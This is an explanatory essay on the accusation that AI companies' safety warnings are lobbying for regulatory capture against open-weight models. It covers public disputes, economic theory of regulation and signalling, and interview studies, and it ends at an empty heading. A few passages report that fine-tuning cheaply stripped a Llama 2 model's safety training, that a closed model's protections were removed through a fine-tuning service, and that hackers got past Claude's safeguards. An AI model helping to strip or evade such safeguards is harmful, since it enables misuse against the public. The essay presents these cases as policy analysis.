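# Are AI Companies' Safety Warnings Lobbying? Public Statements, Open Models and Government Policy

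## The accusation and its background

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also issue some of the most serious warnings about them. Executives at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind have said that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that it might escape human control. They have also asked governments for rules. Since 2023, some researchers, investors and officials have replied that the warnings are a form of lobbying. They say the companies frighten lawmakers to win regulation that would be too burdensome for smaller competitors, especially developers of models that anyone can download for free. The companies deny this. Much of the dispute concerns the difference between two ways of releasing a model.

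### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta's Llama is a well-known American example. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and customers can use it only through an app or a paid programming interface. The OECD treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer may publish weights but withhold documentation or attach a restrictive licence. Most people in this dispute say "open source" when they mean open weights.

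The safety difference between closed and open-weight models is how much control the developer keeps after release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the deployer of a closed model can add content filters and, because it controls every point of access, enforce its rules on use. It can ban a user or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer gives up those powers on release because it cannot recall copies on other people's machines.

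Safeguards in an open model are also easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training, called fine-tuning, can undo the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. It cites another in which a team removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. Closed models therefore share the weakness, but their developers can block the method afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model, though removing harmful material from the training data helps.

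The same facts have a commercial side. Any hosting company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, and competition among hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running the hardware. A closed developer has to charge enough to recover the cost of training as well. It can do so only while its model is clearly better than the free ones, and according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026) open-weight models are rapidly closing that gap. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, doubted that apps and serving infrastructure alone could justify the closed companies' valuations. (Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.)

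OpenAI has given both safety and commercial reasons for keeping its models closed. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering models as a service lets the company monitor misuse and act on it. He also said that the arrangement serves "in part to protect its intellectual property". Fortune (2023) quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change.

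Distillation lets a rival copy part of a closed model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. A company that sells access to a closed model is therefore also selling possible training material, and if the rival publishes the second model's weights, the copied ability can't be withdrawn. The practice became a point of contention in the 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models.

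Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Capture can produce rules too weak to bind anyone, but these critics usually mean rules so demanding that only the largest firms can comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this mechanism in July 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had converged on calls for regulation. Their companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a certification process requires, while most startups and open-source projects do not.

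### From a Senate hearing to a "DMV for AI"

The accusation took shape around Altman's appearance before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, which he did not quantify, with internal and external testing before release. He also told the senators that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source efforts, but added, "We still need them to comply with things." The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, afterwards called him "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* contrasted that remark with the rough treatment technology executives usually get from Congress. Sceptics saw a market leader asking the government to keep out competitors. That September, according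 to Fortune, the investor Bill Gurley told an audience that the incumbents were "spreading a negative open-source message" because open source was their biggest threat.

At the end of October 2023, two prominent scientists made the accusation in the form it has kept since. One of them, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post reproduced by DailyAI that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and were attempting regulatory capture. He distinguished these three from academics who shared the companies' fears, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who he said were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. LeCun himself feared that a handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everybody reads and sees.

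Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said much the same to the *Australian Financial Review* within days. He said that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were creating fear of human extinction. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him calling this fear "a weapon for lobbyists". Ng objected to licensing in particular, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he favoured "thoughtful regulation" of other kinds.

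In October 2025 the accusation came from inside the White House. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), that compared humanity to a child who switches on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He said that he was "deeply afraid" but also an optimist about the technology. His proposals were mild compared with his imagery. He said the public should force AI companies to share economic data, monitor for harm to children and publish details about systems whose goals diverge from their makers' intentions. He proposed no licences and did not mention open-weight models. He did say that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan rather than an observation.

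David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as President Trump's "AI czar", replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). The accusation arose from a dispute over a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the White House had backed. Anthropic opposed the ban and, after it failed, endorsed SB 53, a California safety bill (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). Sacks was complaining about state laws and startups, whereas LeCun and Ng had complained about open models.

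Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, would prefer a single federal standard, and had backed the California bill only because Congress had not acted. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could help the whole industry. A week later, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

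LeCun turned the argument back to open models the following month. Anthropic had reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government used Claude to run a largely automated hacking campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," LeCun replied, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven Hacking Campaign Linked to China* (2025). He said the companies were using "dubious studies" to frighten people "so that open source models are regulated out of existence." Claude is a closed model, so the incident was at most indirect evidence about open ones. Either side could cite it, because the hackers got past a closed model's safeguards, but the developer could notice them and cut them off.

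Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, on a podcast he co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the investor Gavin Baker repeated a second-hand story on the podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's chief communications officer called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed remark hubristic and again accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet, this time naming both startups and open-source models as the victims.

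*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) summarises Amodei's long reply. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power but blamed the computing resources that strong models require, not regulation. He argued that open-weight models only shift that power towards whoever owns the most chips. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that good rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while still addressing their particular dangers. Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

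All of the accusers have a stake in the dispute. LeCun made both his charges while employed by Meta, whose strategy at the time relied on open models, although by November 2025 he was reportedly preparing to leave, according to The Decoder. Ng runs businesses that teach AI and launch AI startups, and both do better when good models are cheap. Gurley and Baker are technology investors who could make or lose money depending on which companies win the market. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, held 438 investments in companies with some claim to the AI label, according to a *New York Times* count cited in Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work*. The White House waived ethics restrictions to let him keep such holdings, a decision Senator Warren's office (2025) complained about. Sacks denied that they conflicted with his duties, as The Block's *David Sacks rejects fresh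 conflict of interest claims* (2025) reports. The accused have at least as much at stake. In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, with revenue reportedly running at $65 billion a year.

### The argument, step by step

The accusers have made their case mostly in posts and interviews. Put as strongly as it can be, it runs like this:

1. Open-weight models threaten the income of closed developers, because customers will not pay much for a closed model once they can have a comparable one for little more than the cost of running it.
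2. Licences, compulsory testing and duties to monitor users would burden startups and open-weight developers more than large closed developers. Some duties an open-weight developer could not meet at all, since it cannot watch or recall the copies.
3. Lawmakers depend on the developers for much of what they know about the danger, so alarming statements from developers make such rules more likely.
4. The companies understand this, and they would warn less, or ask for different rules, if the advantage were not there.
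5. The evidence of danger, and especially of extra danger from open-weight models, is too weak to account for the warnings by itself.
6. The advantage is therefore the best explanation of the warnings, and lawmakers should discount them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* independently supports the third premise, finding that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. Whether the second premise holds depends on the rule. A revenue exemption like the one in SB 53 answers the complaint about startups but does not help a company as large as Meta that publishes its weights. An open-weight developer can, however, meet a requirement to publish a safety plan as well as any other developer.

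The accusation depends mostly on the fourth premise, which does not require anybody to lie. A company can hire and promote people whose honest fears happen to suit its business, and not fund work on other honest fears. Every speaker would then be sincere, but the company would still warn less if warnings did not help its business. This version of the accusation is harder to refute than a charge of cynicism. It is also harder to confirm, because a company without this bias would make the same sincere statements.

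### Benefit, purpose and falsehood

LeCun's two sentences to Murphy make three separate claims. The first is that closed developers would gain if rules drove open models out of existence. The second, implied by the words "so that", is that the companies issue the warnings for the sake of that gain. The third, made by the phrase "dubious studies", is that the warnings are false or at least badly supported. Any of the three can be true without the others. For example, a firm that builds flood barriers profits from flood warnings and may well issue them to increase sales, but the warnings may still be accurate.

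Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Establishing benefit requires comparing what a rule would cost different firms. Establishing purpose requires internal documents, testimony from insiders, or cases in which a company has to choose between its stated belief and its interest. Experiments on the models can show whether a warning is false, whatever the motives of the people who raised it.

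Replies to the accusation often address only one of its three parts. Amodei disputes the benefit when he says that damaging startups would hurt his own customers. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". His judgment addresses their purpose but not whether the danger they fear is real.

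There are several rival explanations of the warnings. On the sincerity reading, companies warn because their people believe the warnings. LeCun and Ng hold the competition reading, that companies warn to bring about rules that burden their rivals. On the deregulation reading, companies use safety talk to replace binding rules with weak or voluntary ones. On the marketing reading, the warnings advertise the product to customers, investors and governments, because a frightening product seems impressive. 404 Media observed during the Clark affair that many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree with Sacks that the fear was self-serving, but for the marketing reason, that it makes the companies seem more valuable and powerful.

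More than one of these can be true of the same company. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti cites, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried about the technology. But he calls its mission hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while continuing to build the systems it warns about.

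## Economic theory: when a safety warning pays the firm that gives it

Decades before anyone accused an AI company of asking the government to regulate its own industry, economists had worked out why a company might do so. Their models are relevant to two premises of the accusation: that safety rules would burden open-weight developers more than closed ones, and that the companies would warn less if they had nothing to gain. The models can't prove either premise, because they describe only what a firm would do under stated assumptions, but they do help in deciding which facts to look for.

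### Why an industry might ask for rules

Governments have powers that companies lack, such as collecting taxes and forbidding people to trade. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries try to use these powers, and that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An influential industry could ask for cash, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Because cash attracts newcomers who then share it, Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in one new trunk airline since 1938. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, a substitute for their product. Open-weight models are roughly that kind of substitute for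 paid access to closed models.

Stigler's most detailed case concerned railroads and trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, since trucks threatened the railroads mainly on short hauls. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. Heavy trucks do damage weak roads, so the limits had a sound public reason as well as reflecting the interests of railroads and farmers.

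Stigler argued that voters tolerate such rules because each loses too little to make the subject worth studying, while the industry has a great deal at stake. He also thought the largest firms don't always get their way, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers fit this pattern.

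Economists have since softened the theory. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists five weaknesses in the article, starting with overclaiming. Sam Peltzman, who had extended the theory in the 1970s, kept its insight but stopped treating it as absolute. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he holds that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

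The equivalent in AI would be a law requiring developers to get official approval before releasing a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme for frontier models and acknowledges that, according to several analyses, requiring approval could concentrate development in large organisations.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The price-cutter loses money now for uncertain profits later, and it usually loses money faster than its victim because it is larger. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take such losses, because the rivals produce less straight away and it can then raise its price or take more of the market even if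 none of them leaves. Salop and Scheffman list government regulation among the means, and note that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The tactic pays if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge at its current output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose the fringe has 40% of the market, and a 1% rise in price leads it to supply 2% more and customers to buy 1% less. A rule that adds $1 to the fringe's cost of producing each extra unit then raises the price by about 44 cents, or (0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 1). The dominant firm gains if complying costs it less than that per unit. If customers found the product harder to do without and bought only 0.2% less, the price would rise by 80 cents.

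Many safety duties are fixed costs, which a developer pays whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If a law's audits, security measures and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40% and probably go out of business. If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company would pay nothing and the large one would still pay $20 million, so the large one couldn't be supporting this version in order to raise the small one's costs. It might still gain an advantage over firms just above the threshold, because a company with $600 million in revenue would spend 3.3% of it on compliance, about seventeen times the large company's share.

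Salop and Scheffman studied costs that rise with output, and Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* extended the analysis to fixed costs. A fixed cost doesn't change what a firm spends to serve one more customer, so it gives a surviving rival little reason to raise its prices. The leader therefore benefits mainly if the cost drives a rival out of the market or keeps a new one from entering.

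For the largest open-weight developers, the main difficulty is controlling copies of their models after release. Meta could easily pay $20 million, but it could not monitor or recall downloaded copies at any price. Closed developers already have this control, so a law requiring it would come very close to the standard that shuts out rivals at no cost to the firm proposing it.

Lawmakers can also write rules that favour open developers. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, unless the developer makes money from them. Closed developers then carry the heavier burden. Whether AI regulation favours closed companies therefore depends on what each rule requires, who must comply and who is exempt.

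### Bootleggers, Baptists and rules that help everyone

Stigler and Salop left out people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle came across these people and their self-interested allies as a government economist in the 1970s. He had expected to teach regulators how to avoid needless costs, and was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he might get rid of the costly rules.

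Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Regulators are content too, because a simple ban is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances worked best when the "solution" to a widespread public concern also moved money to an organised group.

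LeCun described the same alliance in 2023 when he said that academics who feared AI were giving ammunition to corporate lobbyists. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* applied Yandle's labels to AI directly, starting from Altman's Senate testimony. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it doesn't discredit the Baptists, since alcohol did harm people regardless of who profited from the closing laws. Yandle's story is more useful for identifying the details on which the allies would disagree, such as heavier penalties for bootlegging, which only the Baptists would have welcomed. In AI, those details are the parts of a bill that add burdens for the company issuing the warning.

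The same people can also play both roles. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, accepts that these alliances "need not be cynical", because people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns. It adds that the resulting rules still tend to burden small firms most. Opponents of regulation have a similar alliance, in which scientists who believe in open research argue alongside investors who want good models to be cheap.

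A company may also support a rule that harms no rival. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a firm that builds a general-purpose AI system, and another that adapts it to a particular use. A weak standard for the second firm alone can backfire, but suitable standards for both can leave both better off than no regulation would, because the law commits each to doing its part. A developer could lobby for such standards out of self-interest without giving anyone grounds to complain.

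### How much a biased warning can convey

The accusers want lawmakers to discount the companies' warnings. Game theorists have studied how large that discount should be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a decision-maker, and whose preferred decision differs somewhat from the decision-maker's. The sender's messages are free to send and nobody can check them, a situation economists now call cheap talk.

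Suppose the risk from an AI system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. The regulator wants the strictness of its rule to match the risk. The company wants a rule that is stricter by 0.1, perhaps because strict rules hurt its competitors, and the regulator knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wanted.

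The company cannot be relied on to report the exact risk honestly. If the regulator believed every report, a company that saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the rule it preferred. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and the reports would soon be uninformative.

A vaguer arrangement can last, in which the company says only "low" or "high" and the dividing line is at 0.3. If the regulator hears "low", it knows the risk is between 0 and 0.3 and sets the rule in the middle, at 0.15. If it hears "high", it sets the rule at 0.65. A company that sees a risk of exactly 0.3 would like a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers the milder rule if the risk is lower and the stricter rule if the risk is higher, so it never has a reason to lie.

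The example allows two messages but not three. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, derives the general solution, in which each dividing line equals twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus four times the bias. If the first line is x, the second is 2x + 0.4 and the third is 3x + 1.2. With three messages, the third line has to fall at 1, the top of the scale, so x would have to be negative, which is impossible because the scale starts at 0.

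This hurts both sides. Risks of 0.35 and 0.95 produce the same rule, which is too strict by 0.3 in the first case and too lax by 0.3 in the second. The regulator still does much better by listening to the company than by ignoring it, with an average squared error of about 0.03, compared with 0.08 if it always set the rule at 0.5. The company would also do better on average if it could bind itself to tell the exact truth, because it loses more from the regulator's distrust than it gains by exaggerating.

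The larger the company's bias, the less it can convey. At a bias of 0.05 it can credibly send up to three distinct messages, and at 0.25 or more it can convey nothing. It can also convey nothing if it wants the strictest possible rule whatever the risk. A commercial interest in regulation is therefore not enough reason to ignore the warnings altogether. The interest would have to be so strong that the company would say the same thing if its systems were harmless. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling, because Crawford and Sobel's game always has an outcome in which the regulator ignores every message, so the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the regulator is right to ignore them.

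Real lawmakers have some advantages over the regulator in the model. They hear from several companies, and Wolitzky shows that a decision-maker can sometimes extract the whole truth by comparing advisers who have different biases. A warning about open models is more credible if a company that publishes its weights agrees with it. False statements in congressional testimony and securities filings can also bring legal penalties, so these fall somewhere between cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure, the two ends of the range in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. On the other hand, the regulator in the model knows exactly how biased the company is, while people in the AI dispute disagree about that.

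### Acts that cost something

A company that believes its own warnings has good reason to look for a more convincing way to express them. The economist Michael Spence described one such way in 1973, using the example of the job market. Employers can't directly observe an applicant's ability, but they can see a degree. If able people find studying easier, a degree may be worth the effort for them and not for others. Employers can then rely on it as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts signals of this kind, which are harder for some senders than for others, with burning money, which costs every sender the same. An expensive publicity campaign about safety is closer to burning money, because any company that expected a large enough return could pay for one.

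CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). CSET counts a statement or action as a costly signal if the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price for backing down. It describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, made before an audience that would notice a breach.
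- **Sunk costs:** spending that the sender cannot recover, such as the construction of testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** a price that falls due later, such as continued verification of a system after release.
- **Reducible costs:** an outlay now that the sender may earn back, such as research into models whose workings people can interpret.

One of the brief's own examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable.

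A promise constrains a company only while breaking it would harm the company more than keeping it. CDT, a digital-rights organisation, made this point to California's advisers on AI policy in *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025). It argued that more capable models may earn more, so a company would lose more by delaying one to keep a commitment. It cited a report that Google had already broken a 2023 promise to publish information about each significant new model.

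Other acts can be read as either costly or profitable. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page document about Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it judged too dangerous for broad release. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, at least temporarily, which supports the view that its warning was sincere. But it also told customers and investors that it had built a model too powerful for general sale. Calculating the net cost would require estimates of the lost revenue and the value of the publicity.

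A firm's decision to keep its own weights secret is even weaker evidence, because it has an ordinary commercial explanation. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a case in which an established developer restricts openness only to stop a new entrant from taking its customer.

### Four readings and what they predict

These models make the four readings of a warning more precise. If the sincerity reading is right, the company would give much the same warning even with no commercial reason to. Under the competition reading, the company gives the warning to raise its rivals' costs. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* stated this reading bluntly in its subtitle: "They want to hold back open-source competitors".

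*Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the LessWrong forum, notes that OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category in European law. This points towards the deregulation reading, that safety talk helps to keep binding rules away.

If safety warnings are marketing, they can benefit a firm without any government action. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a developer that sells access to its AI model to firms that bear the costs if the model is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so a reputation for taking danger seriously is worth money to the developer. But in the same analysis, audits and fines increase safety while reducing the industry's profits, so a company that warns only to profit from its reputation would not ask for them.

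The readings lead to different expectations about what a company does when it isn't giving speeches.

| Reading | Private lobbying | Rule design | Timing of warnings | Costly acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Asks for roughly what it asks for in public | Accepts duties that bind itself; may still want limits on open weights if it thinks them dangerous | Follows new evidence of danger, including at awkward moments | Delays or withholds products, and pays for checks it does not control |
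| Competition | Fights exemptions for open-weight developers | Prefers licences, high fixed costs and duties to monitor users | Increases as open-weight rivals catch up or a bill comes to a vote | Accepts costs only where rivals bear more |
| Deregulation | Works to weaken or delay rules it has praised | Prefers voluntary commitments, self-assessment and preemption of state laws | Increases when binding rules become likely | Makes promises it can drop cheaply |
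| Marketing | Spends little effort on the danger it describes | Has no strong preference | Coincides with product launches and fundraising | Chooses acts that attract attention, such as a limited release |

Private lobbying is the most informative column, since a company has less reason to perform where the public can't see, but it is also the hardest to observe. In June 2026, for example, an executive order asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. The order had reportedly specified 90 days until lobbyists objected, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). That would support the deregulation reading only for companies that had publicly called for more testing and privately asked for less.

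Timing is the least informative evidence. Developers test a model shortly before they launch it, so even an honest warning will often appear in the same week as the advertising. Support for limits on open weights doesn't separate the first two readings either. A company that sincerely believes an unrecallable model could help start an epidemic will want restrictions, and so will one that wants to be rid of a cheap competitor. The two companies would differ over an exemption that helps open-weight rivals without adding danger, which the sincere company has no reason to oppose.

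### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. The new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an observer thinks a company's warnings are equally likely to be sincere or strategic (made for any of the three self-interested reasons). Suppose also that a strategic company would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.9 and a sincere one with probability 0.8. If the company warns, the probability that it is strategic rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The observer has learned almost nothing about the company's motive, because both kinds of company are likely to warn. People who quote an executive's frightening remarks as proof of lobbying or of honesty are relying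 on this kind of weak evidence.

Suppose the company next does something expensive, such as cancelling a profitable release, and that a strategic company would do this with probability 0.1 and a sincere one with probability 0.5. The odds that the company is strategic fall to 0.225 to 1, which lowers the probability from 53% to 18%. If the act was also good publicity, a strategic company might have done it with probability 0.4, and the estimate would fall only to 47%. Suppose instead that the company had secretly lobbied against a rule it had endorsed, and that a strategic company was three times as likely to do so as a sincere one. The estimate would then rise from 53% to 77%.

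These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also treats each piece of evidence as separate, but a company that cancels a release and then gives a speech about the cancellation has supplied only one piece. Finally, it assumes a company has one motive or the other, when it can easily have both. For a company with both, a better question is how much of its warning, and which of its proposals, it would drop if the commercial advantage disappeared.

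### What would prove capture

Even a company with thoroughly selfish motives may fail to influence the government. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers find capture almost everywhere and seldom prove it. They reserve the word for cases in which policy favours the industry over the public consistently or repeatedly, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims that capture has happened should meet three requirements:

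1. Offer an account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to show it wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard rules out Stigler's own method, which was to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. A later chapter of their book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds that policy may match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public want the same thing.

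Private documents are also limited as evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested person made a prediction. A leaked memo in which an AI executive predicted that licensing would eliminate open models would be strong evidence of motive, but it would not show that the government adopted the rule, that the company's efforts helped to bring it about, or that the public was worse off.

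The first requirement is the hardest in the AI dispute. Whether a restriction on open-weight models serves the public depends on their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what existing tools and closed models allow. People who disagree about that risk will also disagree about whether the same law is capture or protection. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* observes that scholars have never found an objective test for capture, because the usual definitions depend on value judgements.

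Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits but does not eliminate them. Proof that Anthropic or OpenAI had shaped a safety law to its advantage would therefore not be enough to justify repeal. If the capture was weak, amending the law would be better.

Industries can also capture policy to remove rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for much of the alarm about capture in recent decades. One of their examples is preemption, which officials under President George W. Bush used to override state regulation. The deregulation reading amounts to a charge of corrosive capture, as does the suspicion that technology investors were behind the White House's support for a ban on state AI laws. Anyone who makes that charge has to meet the same three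 requirements as Sacks.

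## Interviews and document studies of how AI companies influence policy

A claim of capture requires evidence that the industry sought a policy change and helped bring it about. Researchers have looked for such influence by interviewing people who watch the lobbying and analysing what companies submit to governments. They have found plenty of pressure for weak rules or none, as the deregulation reading predicts, and much less pressure for rules that would burden open-weight developers.

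### What policy experts report

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people from American, European and British think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industries influence governments and asked which mattered most in AI. The experts mentioned six most often.

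| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Examples the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Framing the problem for officials; promoting the companies' own safety standards |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories and promoting sympathetic researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data; publicising flattering uses of AI |
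| Status | 7 | Trading on the prestige of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles; co-hosting media events |

Most of the agenda-setting the experts described opposed regulation. Companies told officials that rules would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Some companies opposed rules on open models because "open source is an engine of economic growth". Defenders of open models therefore lobby too, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate accusers, such as LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who stand to gain from alleging regulatory capture.

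Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. A think-tank executive said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, so keeping rivals out was not yet a goal. That reason no longer applies, as Anthropic's revenue shows. An economist thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. That holds for startups that want to train a frontier model, but not for a company like Meta, which can pay for the training and then give the weights away.

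The former congressional staffer's account was closer to the competition reading. The staffer suggested that large companies may want the government to write their existing practices into law, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. That would be a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, but the staffer did not claim that companies had done it.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. There was little binding policy to capture, and they didn't agree on what such policy should achieve. They named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

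The sample was small and not random, and came partly from the researchers' own contacts. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, but they base this on press reports rather than their interviews.

### How safety tests can become an argument against a law

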